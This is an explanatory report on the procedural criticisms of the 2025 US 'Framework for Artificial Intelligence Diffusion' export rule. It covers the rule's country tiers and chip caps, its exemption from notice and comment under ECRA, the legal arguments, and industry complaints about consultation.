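# Procedural objections to the 2025 AI diffusion rule: no prior notice, little consultation, and issue in an administration's last week

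## The AI diffusion rule and the week it was issued

The AI diffusion rule was a United States regulation that limited how many advanced AI chips companies could ship to most countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses, released it on January 13, 2025, one week before President Joe Biden left office. Its title was "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", where "diffusion" means the spread of AI capability from country to country. BIS wanted data centers around the world to use American chips, but it also wanted to keep the largest clusters of those chips in the United States and closely allied states, and to keep the chips out of China.

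BIS never enforced the rule. Two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, and in November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of it. In the meantime, companies, lawmakers and foreign governments had attacked both the rule's contents and how BIS had made it.

### Export licenses and the chips they cover

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most goods leave the United States without one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the President power over exports and directs the Commerce Department to do most of the work of controlling them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, writes in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, decides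 which of them need a license and for which destinations, and investigates violations.

BIS also tells applicants in advance how it is likely to decide. Under a "presumption of approval", an exporter can expect a license unless something is wrong with the deal, and under a "presumption of denial", the exporter can expect a refusal. A "license exception" lets the exporter ship without applying if the shipment meets set conditions.

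US export rules can also cover goods made abroad. If a foreign factory uses US technology or software to make an advanced chip, BIS can treat the chip as subject to those rules. This is how BIS controls chips made in Taiwan to American designs.

BIS had used these powers to restrict exports of AI chips since October 2022, and tightened the restrictions in October 2023, mainly to slow China's development of AI for military use and surveillance. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the controls before the diffusion rule essentially covered China and a handful of other countries. Under the new rule, an exporter would need a license to send an advanced AI chip to any country, including Canada, unless an exception applied.

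### Three tiers

The rule divided countries into three groups, and what a buyer could get depended on its group. BIS did not number the groups, but lawyers and journalists soon called them tiers.

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A license exception let exporters ship any quantity of chips to these partners if the buyer signed a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips on to companies from outside the group without permission.

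Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, lists them, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cyprus. The rule changed little about these countries' access to chips, since BIS was already denying most applications.

All other countries were in Tier 2. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a research firm's study of the assumptions behind US AI policy, describes the tier as running "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia". It included Israel and Singapore. The tiers also divided both NATO and the European Union, with Germany and Spain in Tier 1 and Poland and Portugal in Tier 2. As Gibson Dunn's lawyers read the rule, Washington believed that all the Tier 2 governments had yet to adopt the kind of chip controls that Tier 1 governments had.

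BIS determined a buyer's tier by the buyer's location and by where the company, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters. A Chinese firm's data center in Malaysia counted as Chinese, and a Swiss firm's data center in Germany could not use the Tier 1 exception.

### The country cap, in chips

The most criticized part of the rule was its cap on chips for each Tier 2 country. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the regulatory text as reproduced by the online archive AGORA, allows each such country 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027 combined, excluding chips that arrived before 2025. BIS would presume approval of applications up to that amount and apply a "policy of denial" beyond it. (Gibson Dunn and others call this a presumption of denial, which is slightly softer than BIS's wording.)

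Total processing performance, or TPP, measures a chip's computing power. Roughly, it is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The usual yardstick is the H100, a data center chip that Nvidia brought out in 2022. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so:

1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP for one H100

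790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s for one country

The Biden White House used the same conversion. Its fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), put the cap at 50,000 advanced chips per country and the limit for one class of approved company at 320,000 chips. The regulation allows that class of company 5,064 million TPP, or 15,825 TPP per chip.

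The allowance of 50,000 chips is therefore measured in H100 equivalents. A newer chip with twice the computing power of an H100 would have used up the allowance twice as fast. Rhodium Group pointed out that weaker chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count toward it.

The cap applied only to ordinary licenses. BIS left several other ways for a country to obtain advanced chips, so the cap did not limit the total it could hold.

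| Route for chips into a Tier 2 country | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Counts toward the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licenses, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 | Yes |
| The same, if the government gives the US security assurances | up to 1,580 million | about 100,000 | Yes |
| "National validated end user", per company per country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | about 320,000 | No |

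A validated end user is a data center company that BIS has vetted in advance, so it can buy chips without a license for each shipment. The national version was open to companies from Tier 2, one country at a time. The allowance started at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and rose in steps. BIS sized the steps to stay about twelve months, or one chip generation, behind what it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models.

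Companies from Tier 1 could apply for a "universal" version and build almost anywhere outside Tier 3. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in Tier 1 countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. For a firm as large as Microsoft or Google, 7 percent could mean far more than 50,000 chips. The 50,000-chip cap would therefore have most constrained countries whose buyers wanted more than a small order but could not, or would not, go through the vetting. The number of such countries would have depended on how quickly BIS processed applications, which never became known.

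A separate exception covered chips in the supply chain, so that private firms could keep developing, making and storing them outside Tier 3. BIS kept this exception when it rescinded most of the rest.

### The control on model weights

The rule also applied to AI models, which US export law had never controlled before. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. BIS announced in its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), that it would require a license for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS would presume denial of licenses for recipients headquartered outside Tier 1. Tier 1 companies could still hold these weights abroad in facilities that met security standards,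 but not in Tier 3.

The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight model, even if its training had passed the threshold.

### How an agency makes a rule

Federal agencies usually make binding rules through notice and comment, the default procedure under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). The agency publishes a draft, called a proposed rule, which has no legal force. It then accepts written comments from anyone and answers them before the rule becomes binding.

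An interim final rule takes legal effect without a prior proposal. The agency invites comments afterwards and may change the rule in response. BIS often uses this form, and chose it for the diffusion rule, because ECRA exempts its work from most of the APA.

A rule's effective date, when it becomes part of the law, is often also its compliance date, when people must start obeying it. In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS set an effective date of January 13, 2025 and a compliance date of May 15 for nearly all of the rule, with some data center security requirements following in January 2026. The comment period also closed on May 15.

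During those four months the rule was law, but exporters did not yet have to follow its new restrictions. BIS explained in its questions and answers, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that companies could nevertheless use the new license exceptions immediately, and that it was counting chips toward the country caps from January 1, almost two weeks before it released the rule.

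### The timeline

- **December 2024:** chip and cloud companies learn of the draft.
- **January 10, 2025:** the government posts the rule for public inspection, by BIS's account.
- **January 13:** BIS and the White House release the rule, and it takes effect.
- **January 15:** the rule appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of regulations. BIS holds a one-hour online briefing at noon.
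- **January 20:** Donald Trump takes office.
- **May 13:** the Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the rule and plans to rescind it.
- **May 15:** the compliance date passes, and comments close.
- **November 19, 2026:** BIS formally rescinds most of the rule, as part of a new interim final rule on remote access to chips.

The entry for January 10 needs some caution because its source, BIS's notice of the briefing, went on file only on January 13, the day of the public announcement. That notice, *Public Briefing on Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gives January 10 as the date of public inspection, when the Office of the Federal Register displays a document before printing it. Outsiders therefore had at most a weekend with the official text before it became law.

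The companies had objected before the official text was released. On the day of release, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics headlined its report *Biden administration moves ahead with much-criticized AI diffusion legislation* (2025). The word "legislation" is an error, since the rule was a regulation and Congress did not vote on it. The law firm Morrison Foerster likewise reported, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), that the administration went ahead despite pushback from chip and AI executives and European Union officials.

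The May 2025 announcement did not repeal the rule. A year later, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect and still in the Code of Federal Regulations, although Commerce was acting as if it were no longer in force. The November 2026 rule repealed it, but Morrison Foerster's lawyers noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that even then BIS kept the supply-chain exception and the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips.

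### Objections to the making and objections to the caps

Critics objected that BIS gave no prior notice, so the public could comment only on a text that was already law, and that it had not properly consulted the companies that make, sell and rent out the chips. They also objected that an outgoing administration should not have issued so large a policy in its last week and left its successor to run it, and that the US government had sorted its allies into tiers without consulting them.

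The White House disputed the complaints about consultation from the start, claiming in its fact sheet ten months of engagement with industry, members of Congress from both parties, and foreign allies and partners. Those complaints therefore rest partly on contested facts, but nobody disputes that BIS published no proposed rule or that it issued the rule a week before the inauguration.

Other critics objected to the limits themselves. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* argues that barring universal validated end users from placing more than 25 percent of their computing power outside Tier 1 would dramatically shrink the market open to American firms. European officials worried about their own supply of chips.

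The same people often made both kinds of complaint in the same letter, but either kind can hold without the other. If BIS had spent a year taking comments and still settled on 50,000 chips per country, the procedural critics would have had little left to object to, but the Brookings argument would be unaffected. A cap of 500,000, released the same way in the same week, would have removed much of the commercial worry but none of the four procedural objections.

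## Whether the law required prior notice and comment

Critics often treated two objections to the missing notice as one. They said that BIS broke the law by issuing the rule without proposing it first, and that this was a bad way to make so large a rule. The legal objection is weak for most of the rule, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual rulemaking procedure in 2018. It is stronger for the control on model weights, but it probably would not have won in court. Whether BIS behaved badly is a matter of judgment and depends partly on how it had made similar rules before.

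### The default procedure and its exceptions

The APA's notice-and-comment requirement is in section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a review of how agencies avoid this procedure, the notice must give the agency's legal authority and either the terms of the planned rule or a description of the issues. The agency must also generally publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. BIS gave no such notice and did not wait the 30 days.

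The APA has exceptions, and two of them might have covered the diffusion rule even if Congress had never passed ECRA.

One exception covers rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function of the United States. Agencies seldom rely on it for major rules. GAO looked at 116 major interim final rules issued without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025, and agencies cited this exception for only three. Some federal courts have also read it narrowly, accepting it only where a public proceeding would have had clearly undesirable consequences abroad, since otherwise almost any rule that affects foreigners would qualify. The diffusion rule would still have had a fair claim to the exception, because BIS was ranking foreign governments by how far it trusted them with chips, and a published draft would have set off lobbying for promotion to Tier 1. But the rule also governed how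 American companies divided their data centers among countries, which looks more like ordinary economic regulation.

The other exception lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", which means finding that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency must explain that finding in the rule. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of GAO's 116 rules. In an earlier review, from 2012, GAO found that agencies tend to use "impracticable" for statutory deadlines, "contrary to the public interest" for emergencies, and "unnecessary" for technical corrections. None of these fits the diffusion rule well. BIS would have struggled to claim an emergency, for example, because nobody had to comply with the rule for four months.

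Congress can also exempt a rule through a separate statute. Agencies cited such statutes for 53 of the 116 rules (many cited more than one ground), and 30 of those 53 concerned a single pandemic loan program for small businesses. ECRA is such a statute, but it covers a whole field of regulation and has no end date.

GAO's figures are a poor guide to how unusual the diffusion rule was among export controls, because GAO counted only major rules, meaning those with the largest economic effects. Its list includes only one Commerce Department rule between 2013 and November 2024, on Atlantic sea scallops, and omits BIS's chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023.

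### The exemption for export controls

BIS relied on section 1762 of ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4821), which provides that the government's functions under ECRA's export-control provisions "shall not be subject to" most of the APA. The excluded sections include 553, so BIS does not have to propose a rule, take comments on it or wait 30 days before it takes effect. They also include 701 through 706, which let people challenge agency action in court. Two exceptions concern the procedure for penalizing violators and do not help anyone who objects to a new rule. Section 552, which requires agencies to publish their rules, still applies.

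Under "Rulemaking Requirements", the diffusion rule uses BIS's standard wording, which cites section 1762 as exempting the action from the APA's requirements for a proposed rule, public participation and a delayed effective date. The bureau has relied on the same section under presidents of both parties. The Trump administration cited section 1762(a) in BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a rule about companies owned by blacklisted firms, to make changes "without prior notice and comment".

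BIS also gave a less technical defense near the start of the diffusion rule. It wrote that ECRA requires the agency's rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely". Because this rule imposed worldwide requirements on a fast-moving industry, BIS had decided that the best way to provide transparency and predictability was to delay the compliance date, so that companies could study the rule and comment on it before they had to comply. In effect, BIS offered companies a chance to comment before compliance instead of before the rule became law. Even this was optional because, as GAO explains, an agency that skips notice under a separate statute may ask for comments afterwards but has no duty to request them or to answer those it gets.

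The Export Administration Act of 1979, which ECRA replaced, exempted export controls from the same sections of the APA but included a statement of intent in favor of public comment (in the U.S. Code under *Administrative procedure and judicial review*). Congress intended the government, "to the extent practicable", to issue new export controls in proposed form, with a meaningful opportunity for comment before they took effect. If a control had to take effect at once, Congress intended the government to take comments afterwards, consider them fully and reissue the rule in final form.

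Section 1762 has no such passage, which suggests that by 2018 Congress no longer expected proposals, or at least no longer wanted to say so in the statute. This weakens the legal case against BIS. It weakens the argument about good practice less, because a critic can point out that Congress's stated view for decades was that export controls should normally start as proposals.

The diffusion rule's authority lines, as AGORA reproduces them, list ECRA, the 1979 Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the President restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. These citations would have given a challenger only weak grounds to argue that the old statement of intent still applied, or that anything resting on IEEPA fell outside the exemption in section 1762. BIS was repeating authority lines already in its regulations, and ECRA had repealed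 nearly all of the 1979 Act, including the statement of intent.

A GAO footnote gives some support to the opposite view. In its May 2026 decision on the administration's refusal to enforce the rule, GAO observed that Commerce would need to take various steps to rescind it, and cited section 553 of the APA for those steps. But the decision was about a different statute, and the footnote does not address section 1762. BIS evidently did not feel bound by it. Morrison Foerster noted that the November 2026 rule, which repealed most of the diffusion rule, took effect on the day of publication, with comments to follow.

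Section 1762(c) does require the President to notify Congress in advance of "any proposed amendments" to the export regulations and to explain their intent and rationale. The notice goes to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs and the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. Congress set no minimum period, so a notice on the day before release might satisfy the requirement, and the clause gives the committees no power to delay or block an amendment. The President also does not have to publish the notice, so the companies that a rule affects may never learn when it was sent or what it contained.

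### The case for the model-weight control

The best legal argument against BIS comes from another part of ECRA, section 1758, codified as *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies*. It requires the President to run a regular interagency process to identify new technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". Under the codified text, this process must "include a notice and comment period". The officials who run it must use several kinds of information, including advice from BIS's outside advisory committees, and must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would stop it from spreading. Commerce must then put appropriate controls on the technologies identified.

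This clause was part of a political bargain. *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls*, a 2018 client alert from the law firm Akin Gump, traces it to bills from late 2017 that would have let a government committee review American companies' investments abroad that might release sensitive technology. Congress decided to handle the problem through export controls, in a regular process with public comment. Companies that accepted the bargain could reasonably have expected to be heard before BIS controlled a new technology.

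The argument against BIS is that section 1762 removes only the APA's notice requirement, while section 1758 imposes a separate one that still applies. Section 1758 does not cover technologies that already count as "critical" under foreign-investment law. Advanced AI chips did, since BIS had put them on its control list in 2022, so the argument does not apply to the country caps and the tiers. Model weights were different, because no US export control had ever covered them. When BIS first asked the public how to identify emerging technologies, in November 2018, it listed 14 broad categories of candidates, including artificial intelligence and machine learning. On this view, BIS controlled an emerging technology without the comment period that Congress had required for such controls.

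BIS could answer, with good reason, that it did not need section 1758, because its general licensing power in ECRA lets it add an item to the control list without first declaring the technology "emerging" or "foundational". The diffusion rule's authority lines cite ECRA as a whole and do not single out section 1758. But if BIS can control any new technology under its general power, the comment requirement becomes optional, since BIS can avoid it by not using either label.

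A second answer is that BIS did provide a comment period, since the clause does not fix when the period must fall. BIS could have pointed to the 2018 request or to the four months of comments that followed the diffusion rule. This answer seems weaker. As Akin Gump noted, Commerce was asking for help with criteria in 2018, not proposing controls, and nobody who commented then could have known that BIS would restrict model weights. Comments that arrive after a control is already law come too late to inform the decision to identify the technology. BIS had nonetheless worked this way before. In August 2022 it used an interim final rule to control four technologies that it expressly called section 1758 technologies.

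Section 1758 requires both an interagency process and public comment before a decision. Gibson Dunn's lawyers described the diffusion rule as the product of a broad interagency process, but it was issued without prior public comment.

The general-power answer is probably the better reading of the statute, because nothing in section 1758 makes that section the only way to control a new technology. The opposing reading is defensible, though, and fits the history better. A court that accepted every step of it would have had grounds to set aside only the control on model weights. The country caps, which drew most of the criticism, would have survived.

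### What a challenger could have asked a court to do

If the APA had applied, a court might have nullified the rule. The Congressional Research Service (2016), which advises Congress, notes that courts sometimes reject an agency's claim that it had good cause to skip notice, and may nullify the rule as a result. They are less likely to nullify it if the agency has taken comments afterwards and replaced the interim rule with a new final one. BIS took comments but never issued a final rule.

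The AI diffusion rule might have met the notice-and-comment requirement even without good cause for skipping prior comment. *The Good Cause Exemption* (2024), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, discusses *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania*, a 2020 Supreme Court case about two interim final rules on insurance cover for contraception. The report reads the decision as suggesting that interim final rules can satisfy the requirement by themselves, so that an agency need not show good cause. But the agencies in that case had gone on to issue final rules after taking comments, so the decision would have been an imperfect precedent for a rule that stopped at the interim stage.

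Challengers could not sue over the diffusion rule under the APA, because section 1762 excludes APA lawsuits as well as APA procedure. That left constitutional claims and claims that BIS had acted *ultra vires*, meaning wholly outside the powers Congress gave it. Courts generally presume that they can hear constitutional claims unless Congress has very clearly barred them, but the Constitution does not entitle companies to comment on a regulation of general application.

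Judges rarely accept that argument. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company sued after BIS put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang. Because ECRA blocked an APA suit, the company argued that BIS had exceeded its powers. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company was unlikely to meet the requirement of showing that BIS had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. In June 2025, the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*.

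This standard would most likely have defeated the argument from section 1758. Under the APA, a judge could have chosen the better reading of the comment clause. In an *ultra vires* suit, the challenger would have had to show that BIS had disobeyed an unmistakable command, and it is hard to call the command unmistakable when lawyers can disagree about whether the section applied and when the comment period had to take place. The duty to notify the two committees would have been even harder to enforce, since Congress created it for its own benefit.

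No court ruled on these points before the Trump administration abandoned the rule, so the conclusion that BIS acted lawfully rests on the text of ECRA and rulings about other export controls. The realistic remedies were political. Congress could have cancelled the rule under the Congressional Review Act, and the next administration could decline to enforce it.

### Whether BIS broke with its own practice

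BIS was allowed to skip notice, but one common charge is that doing so departed from its norms. Critics could point to two recent occasions when it had published a proposal first. In January 2024, BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some of those who train large AI models. In September 2024, it proposed that developers of the most powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters report regularly to the government on their activities. Both proposals dealt with AI and national security and would have applied to many of the same companies as the diffusion rule.

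Neither was an export control, however, and BIS used different laws for them.

| BIS rule | Form | Main legal authority | Prior comment required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Interim final | ECRA | No |
| Chip controls, October 2023 | Interim final | ECRA | No |
| Cloud customer identification, January 2024 | Proposed | IEEPA, through executive orders | Yes, the first order called for a proposal |
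| AI developer reporting, September 2024 | Proposed | Defense Production Act | Yes, normally at least 30 days |
| AI diffusion, January 2025 | Interim final | ECRA | No, with a possible exception for model weights |

IEEPA has no general exemption from the APA, and the 2021 executive order behind the cloud rule directed Commerce to propose regulations for notice and comment. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct and survey industry for national defense, is a closer comparison because Congress also exempted rules under that law from the APA's rulemaking procedure. But Congress separately required agencies to take comments on those rules for at least 30 days, and agencies can waive that requirement only in urgent circumstances. Section 1762 has no similar requirement.

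The right precedents for the diffusion rule are therefore the earlier chip controls. BIS announced the first set on October 7, 2022. Some of it took effect the same day and the rest within two weeks, and BIS took comments afterwards. In October 2023 it responded to those comments in a second interim final rule, which took effect a month after its release, and asked for comments again. BIS usually handles chip controls this way, issuing a rule first and then amending it in response to industry's comments. By that standard the diffusion rule was normal, and the 120 days it allowed before compliance were generous.

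The practice continued after the Biden administration. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on chip licenses for China through *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which it issued directly as a final rule.

The earlier chip rules had a reason for surprise that mostly did not apply to the diffusion rule. They were aimed at China, and Chinese buyers with several months' warning could have bought up the chips that BIS wanted to deny them. The diffusion rule reached almost every country, and most of the companies it burdened were American firms and their customers in friendly states. Those companies knew more than the government about things BIS needed to know, such as how data center operators spread their capacity across borders and how long vetting would take. Prior comment would therefore have been more useful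 here than in 2022. BIS followed its own precedents when it issued the rule without prior comment, but those precedents were for a narrower kind of control.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI policy, recommended in its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) that BIS be required to seek feedback from its outside technical advisers on any proposed control on emerging or foundational technologies. BIS could have taken this modest step without publishing a draft. The ACUS report advises agencies in general to avoid claiming good cause for major rules. BIS made no such claim, since it had a statutory exemption, but the same worry applies to binding people to large rules before hearing from them.

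BIS was also free to propose an export control before imposing it. In July 2024 it published proposed restrictions under ECRA on exports and services to foreign military, intelligence and security bodies, and invited comments before any of them took effect. This proposal is the critics' best evidence on practice because it came from the same officials under the same statute, six months before the diffusion rule.

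The contrast over AI models is also awkward for BIS. In September 2024, it sought public comment on a proposal to require reports from developers training models with more than 10^26 operations. Four months later, it used the same threshold to subject developers to export licensing for model weights, without first seeking comment.

If BIS had published the diffusion rule as a proposal in January 2025, the rule would have bound nobody, and the Trump administration would have decided whether to adopt it. Finishing it might also have taken a long time, since BIS had still not finished the cloud proposal after almost a year.

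## What industry said about not being consulted

Before regulating companies, BIS can formally request public comment, take advice from its standing committees of industry experts, or meet with companies privately. People arguing over the diffusion rule used "consultation" to mean any of these. Companies that complained of no consultation mostly meant that BIS had not formally requested comment, while officials who replied that they had consulted seem to have meant private meetings.

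### What counts as consultation

A formal request for comment lets companies, their competitors and their critics respond to the same text. For example, when BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring AI developers to report every quarter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) recommended annual reports instead.

The technical advisory committees of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are much smaller. The Secretary of Commerce appoints their members, who come from government and from companies whose products BIS controls or might control. Each committee meets about four times a year, and members must keep its internal deliberations strictly confidential, according to BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)*. BIS decides whether to consult them. The *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2025), for the committee that covers computing, provides for consultation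 where Commerce has a "recognized need", including on new regulations. The 2024–2026 charter of BIS's committee on regulations uses the same phrase.

The computing committee was scheduled to meet on July 24, 2024, according to a Federal Register notice (2024). The White House said officials had been talking to outsiders about the rule for several months by then. But neither the industry letters nor the officials' reported remarks mention the committees, so it is unclear whether members saw any of the draft. If they did, the confidentiality rule would have barred them from telling their employers.

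The committees may also have been the wrong people to ask. Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade group for American chip companies, said in June 2025 that committee members are usually "compliance-oriented folks" who may know less than top executives about long-term business plans. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say* (2025) reports that Woolf wanted the government to revive a separate advisory body, the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Export Administration. Long-term business plans were among the things BIS most needed to understand, because the rule set three years of limits on data center construction.

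Private meetings have no set form. Officials choose whom to see and can describe a plan without sharing its text. A company can also request a meeting, which is usually called lobbying. Executives may speak more freely in private than in a public filing, although BIS lets companies mark parts of a written comment as confidential.

### Objections to an unpublished draft

Oracle, which rents out computing power from data centers around the world, publicly objected on December 19, 2024. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Ken Glueck (2024), an executive vice president at the company, described a draft of more than two hundred pages and listed the 20 partner countries the draft favored. He complained that the rule would take effect within weeks "without any consultation with industry". He called for "active engagement" on how chip design, software and data centers depend on one another,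 but did not ask for a particular procedure. He expected that officials who misunderstood AI chips would hand the world market to Chinese suppliers.

Five trade associations wrote to the White House the next day: TechNet, SIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). Their letter, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), went to Jeffrey Zients, Biden's chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. The associations objected to a lack of "meaningful and substantive stakeholder engagement" and asked for a "standard and robust rulemaking process". They expected needless burdens and unintended consequences without one. For example, they feared that exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including foreign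 competitors' sales, to monitor compliance with the caps.

The associations also argued that officials had wrongly classed the rule as "not economically significant". They pointed out that the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold, and claimed that crossing it would have required public participation. However, the executive order they cited applies the threshold to a rule's yearly effect on the economy, not to the value of the industry it regulates. The diffusion rule would probably have crossed the threshold on that measure too, given what 50,000 data center chips cost. But the classification mainly affects how closely the White House reviews a rule and how thoroughly the agency must analyze costs and benefits. It could not have overridden the exemption from notice and comment that Congress had given BIS.

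Over the holidays the complaints became blunter. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) wrote on January 5 that there had been "no consultation or comment period". This time he listed questions he thought the draft left open, including whether chips that only replaced older ones would count toward a country's cap, and how the rule would treat a bank that runs cloud equipment in its own building or a data center that another company manages. He also objected to the rule taking effect 60 days after publication, which he said would turn the American cloud industry "upside down".

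SIA followed on January 6, saying that the government had developed the rule "without industry input". It objected to making so large a policy change during a presidential transition. SIA asked the administration either to issue a proposed rule it could hand to its successor or to leave the matter to the new government, Peter Clarke reported in *SIA, Nvidia slam proposed global restrictions on US AI chip exports*.

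ITI, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, made the clearest procedural request. In a January 7 letter, its chief executive, Jason Oxman, asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to issue any such controls as a proposed rule rather than an interim final or final rule, because of their geopolitical and economic implications. Karen Freifeld's Reuters article, *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access*, quotes his warning that rushing a complex rule "could have significant adverse consequences". Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports* quotes his prediction in the letter that foreign competitors would fill the demand that American companies could not meet, and that a lost lead would be "difficult, if not impossible, to regain".

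BIS released the rule six days after Oxman's letter, in the form that SIA and ITI had both opposed.

### Objections on the day of release

On January 13, SIA's chief executive, John Neuffer, slightly changed the previous week's complaint that industry had no input at all. In the *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), he said the rule had gone ahead "without any meaningful input from industry" and warned of "unintended and lasting damage" to the economy and American competitiveness. In its April comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) used the phrase "without formal industry consultation". The original complaint of no input is hard to reconcile with officials' claim that they met companies, but the April wording is compatible with it.

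Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". BIS had not published the draft, but its contents were not entirely secret, since Finkle had publicly attacked the country caps several days earlier. The phrase about legislative review is also misleading, because ECRA required only a notice to two committees. Nvidia did not ask for a comment period in its statement. It said that it looked forward to a return to the policies of the first Trump administration, and that the rule was already undercutting American interests even though BIS could not enforce it for 120 days.

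Jonathan McHale of CCIA (2025) was more precise, saying that BIS had developed the rule without "formal notice and comment procedures" and that this ruled out "substantive analysis" of its implications. His claim does not depend on whether any private meetings took place. He asked the incoming administration to review both the substance of the rule and the process behind it.

Six associations also wrote to President Biden that day. ITI and SIA signed again, joined by the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council, the chip-equipment group SEMI and the Semiconductor Technology Leadership Council. In the letter, *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), they said they had learned of the plan only "last month", and that BIS had published it without first gathering data from the public or consulting industry and academia. They asked the President to order officials to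 stop publishing last-minute rules made in this way. The request came too late for the diffusion rule, which BIS had released that morning, but the associations were also trying to stop a further rule on memory chips.

The associations argued that the more complicated a technology is, the more likely a hasty rule is to have unintended effects, and that the next administration would have to deal with mistakes it hadn't made. That is plausible, but they overstated their case twice in the letter. They complained of rules with immediate effect, but companies had four months to comply with most of the diffusion rule. The complaint does fit a December 2024 chip rule to which they also objected. They also called BIS's conduct an "unprecedented abandonment" of regulatory norms, but BIS had issued its 2022 and 2023 chip controls without a prior proposal too.

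### The administration's account

Raimondo and Sullivan had answered some of this in a call with reporters on Sunday, January 12. Raimondo said that Commerce had "taken pains" to consult industry and lawmakers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. Sullivan said that agencies had met several times over eight months to write the rule, each time considering what they had heard from the private sector. NTD's *Federal Government Announces New Export Restrictions on AI Tech* (2025) adds that Raimondo claimed input from civil society and experts in Congress. According to the White House's fact sheet, outside engagement lasted ten months, which fits Sullivan's account if officials began talking to outsiders before the agencies started drafting.

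Companies certainly had some contact with the government. Fortune (2025), relaying an earlier press report, wrote that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule. But they may have started lobbying only after learning of the draft, so this does not confirm that officials asked for their views while writing it. Raimondo and Sullivan, as reported, did not name the companies they had heard from or say whether any had seen the text. In the opening of the rule, BIS described it as the product of "extensive U.S. government consideration", a phrase that does not cover consultation with companies.

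In their reported remarks, officials also named no provision that they had changed because of what companies told them. The leaked draft offers some clues:

- **Time to comply:** this went from 60 days, by Glueck's account, to 120. Glueck had attacked the shorter period a week before the release, so industry pressure may have helped. Raimondo gave other reasons for the 120 days, which were also the comment period. Michelle Stoddart (2025), in *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security*, reports that she linked the length to the rule's complexity.
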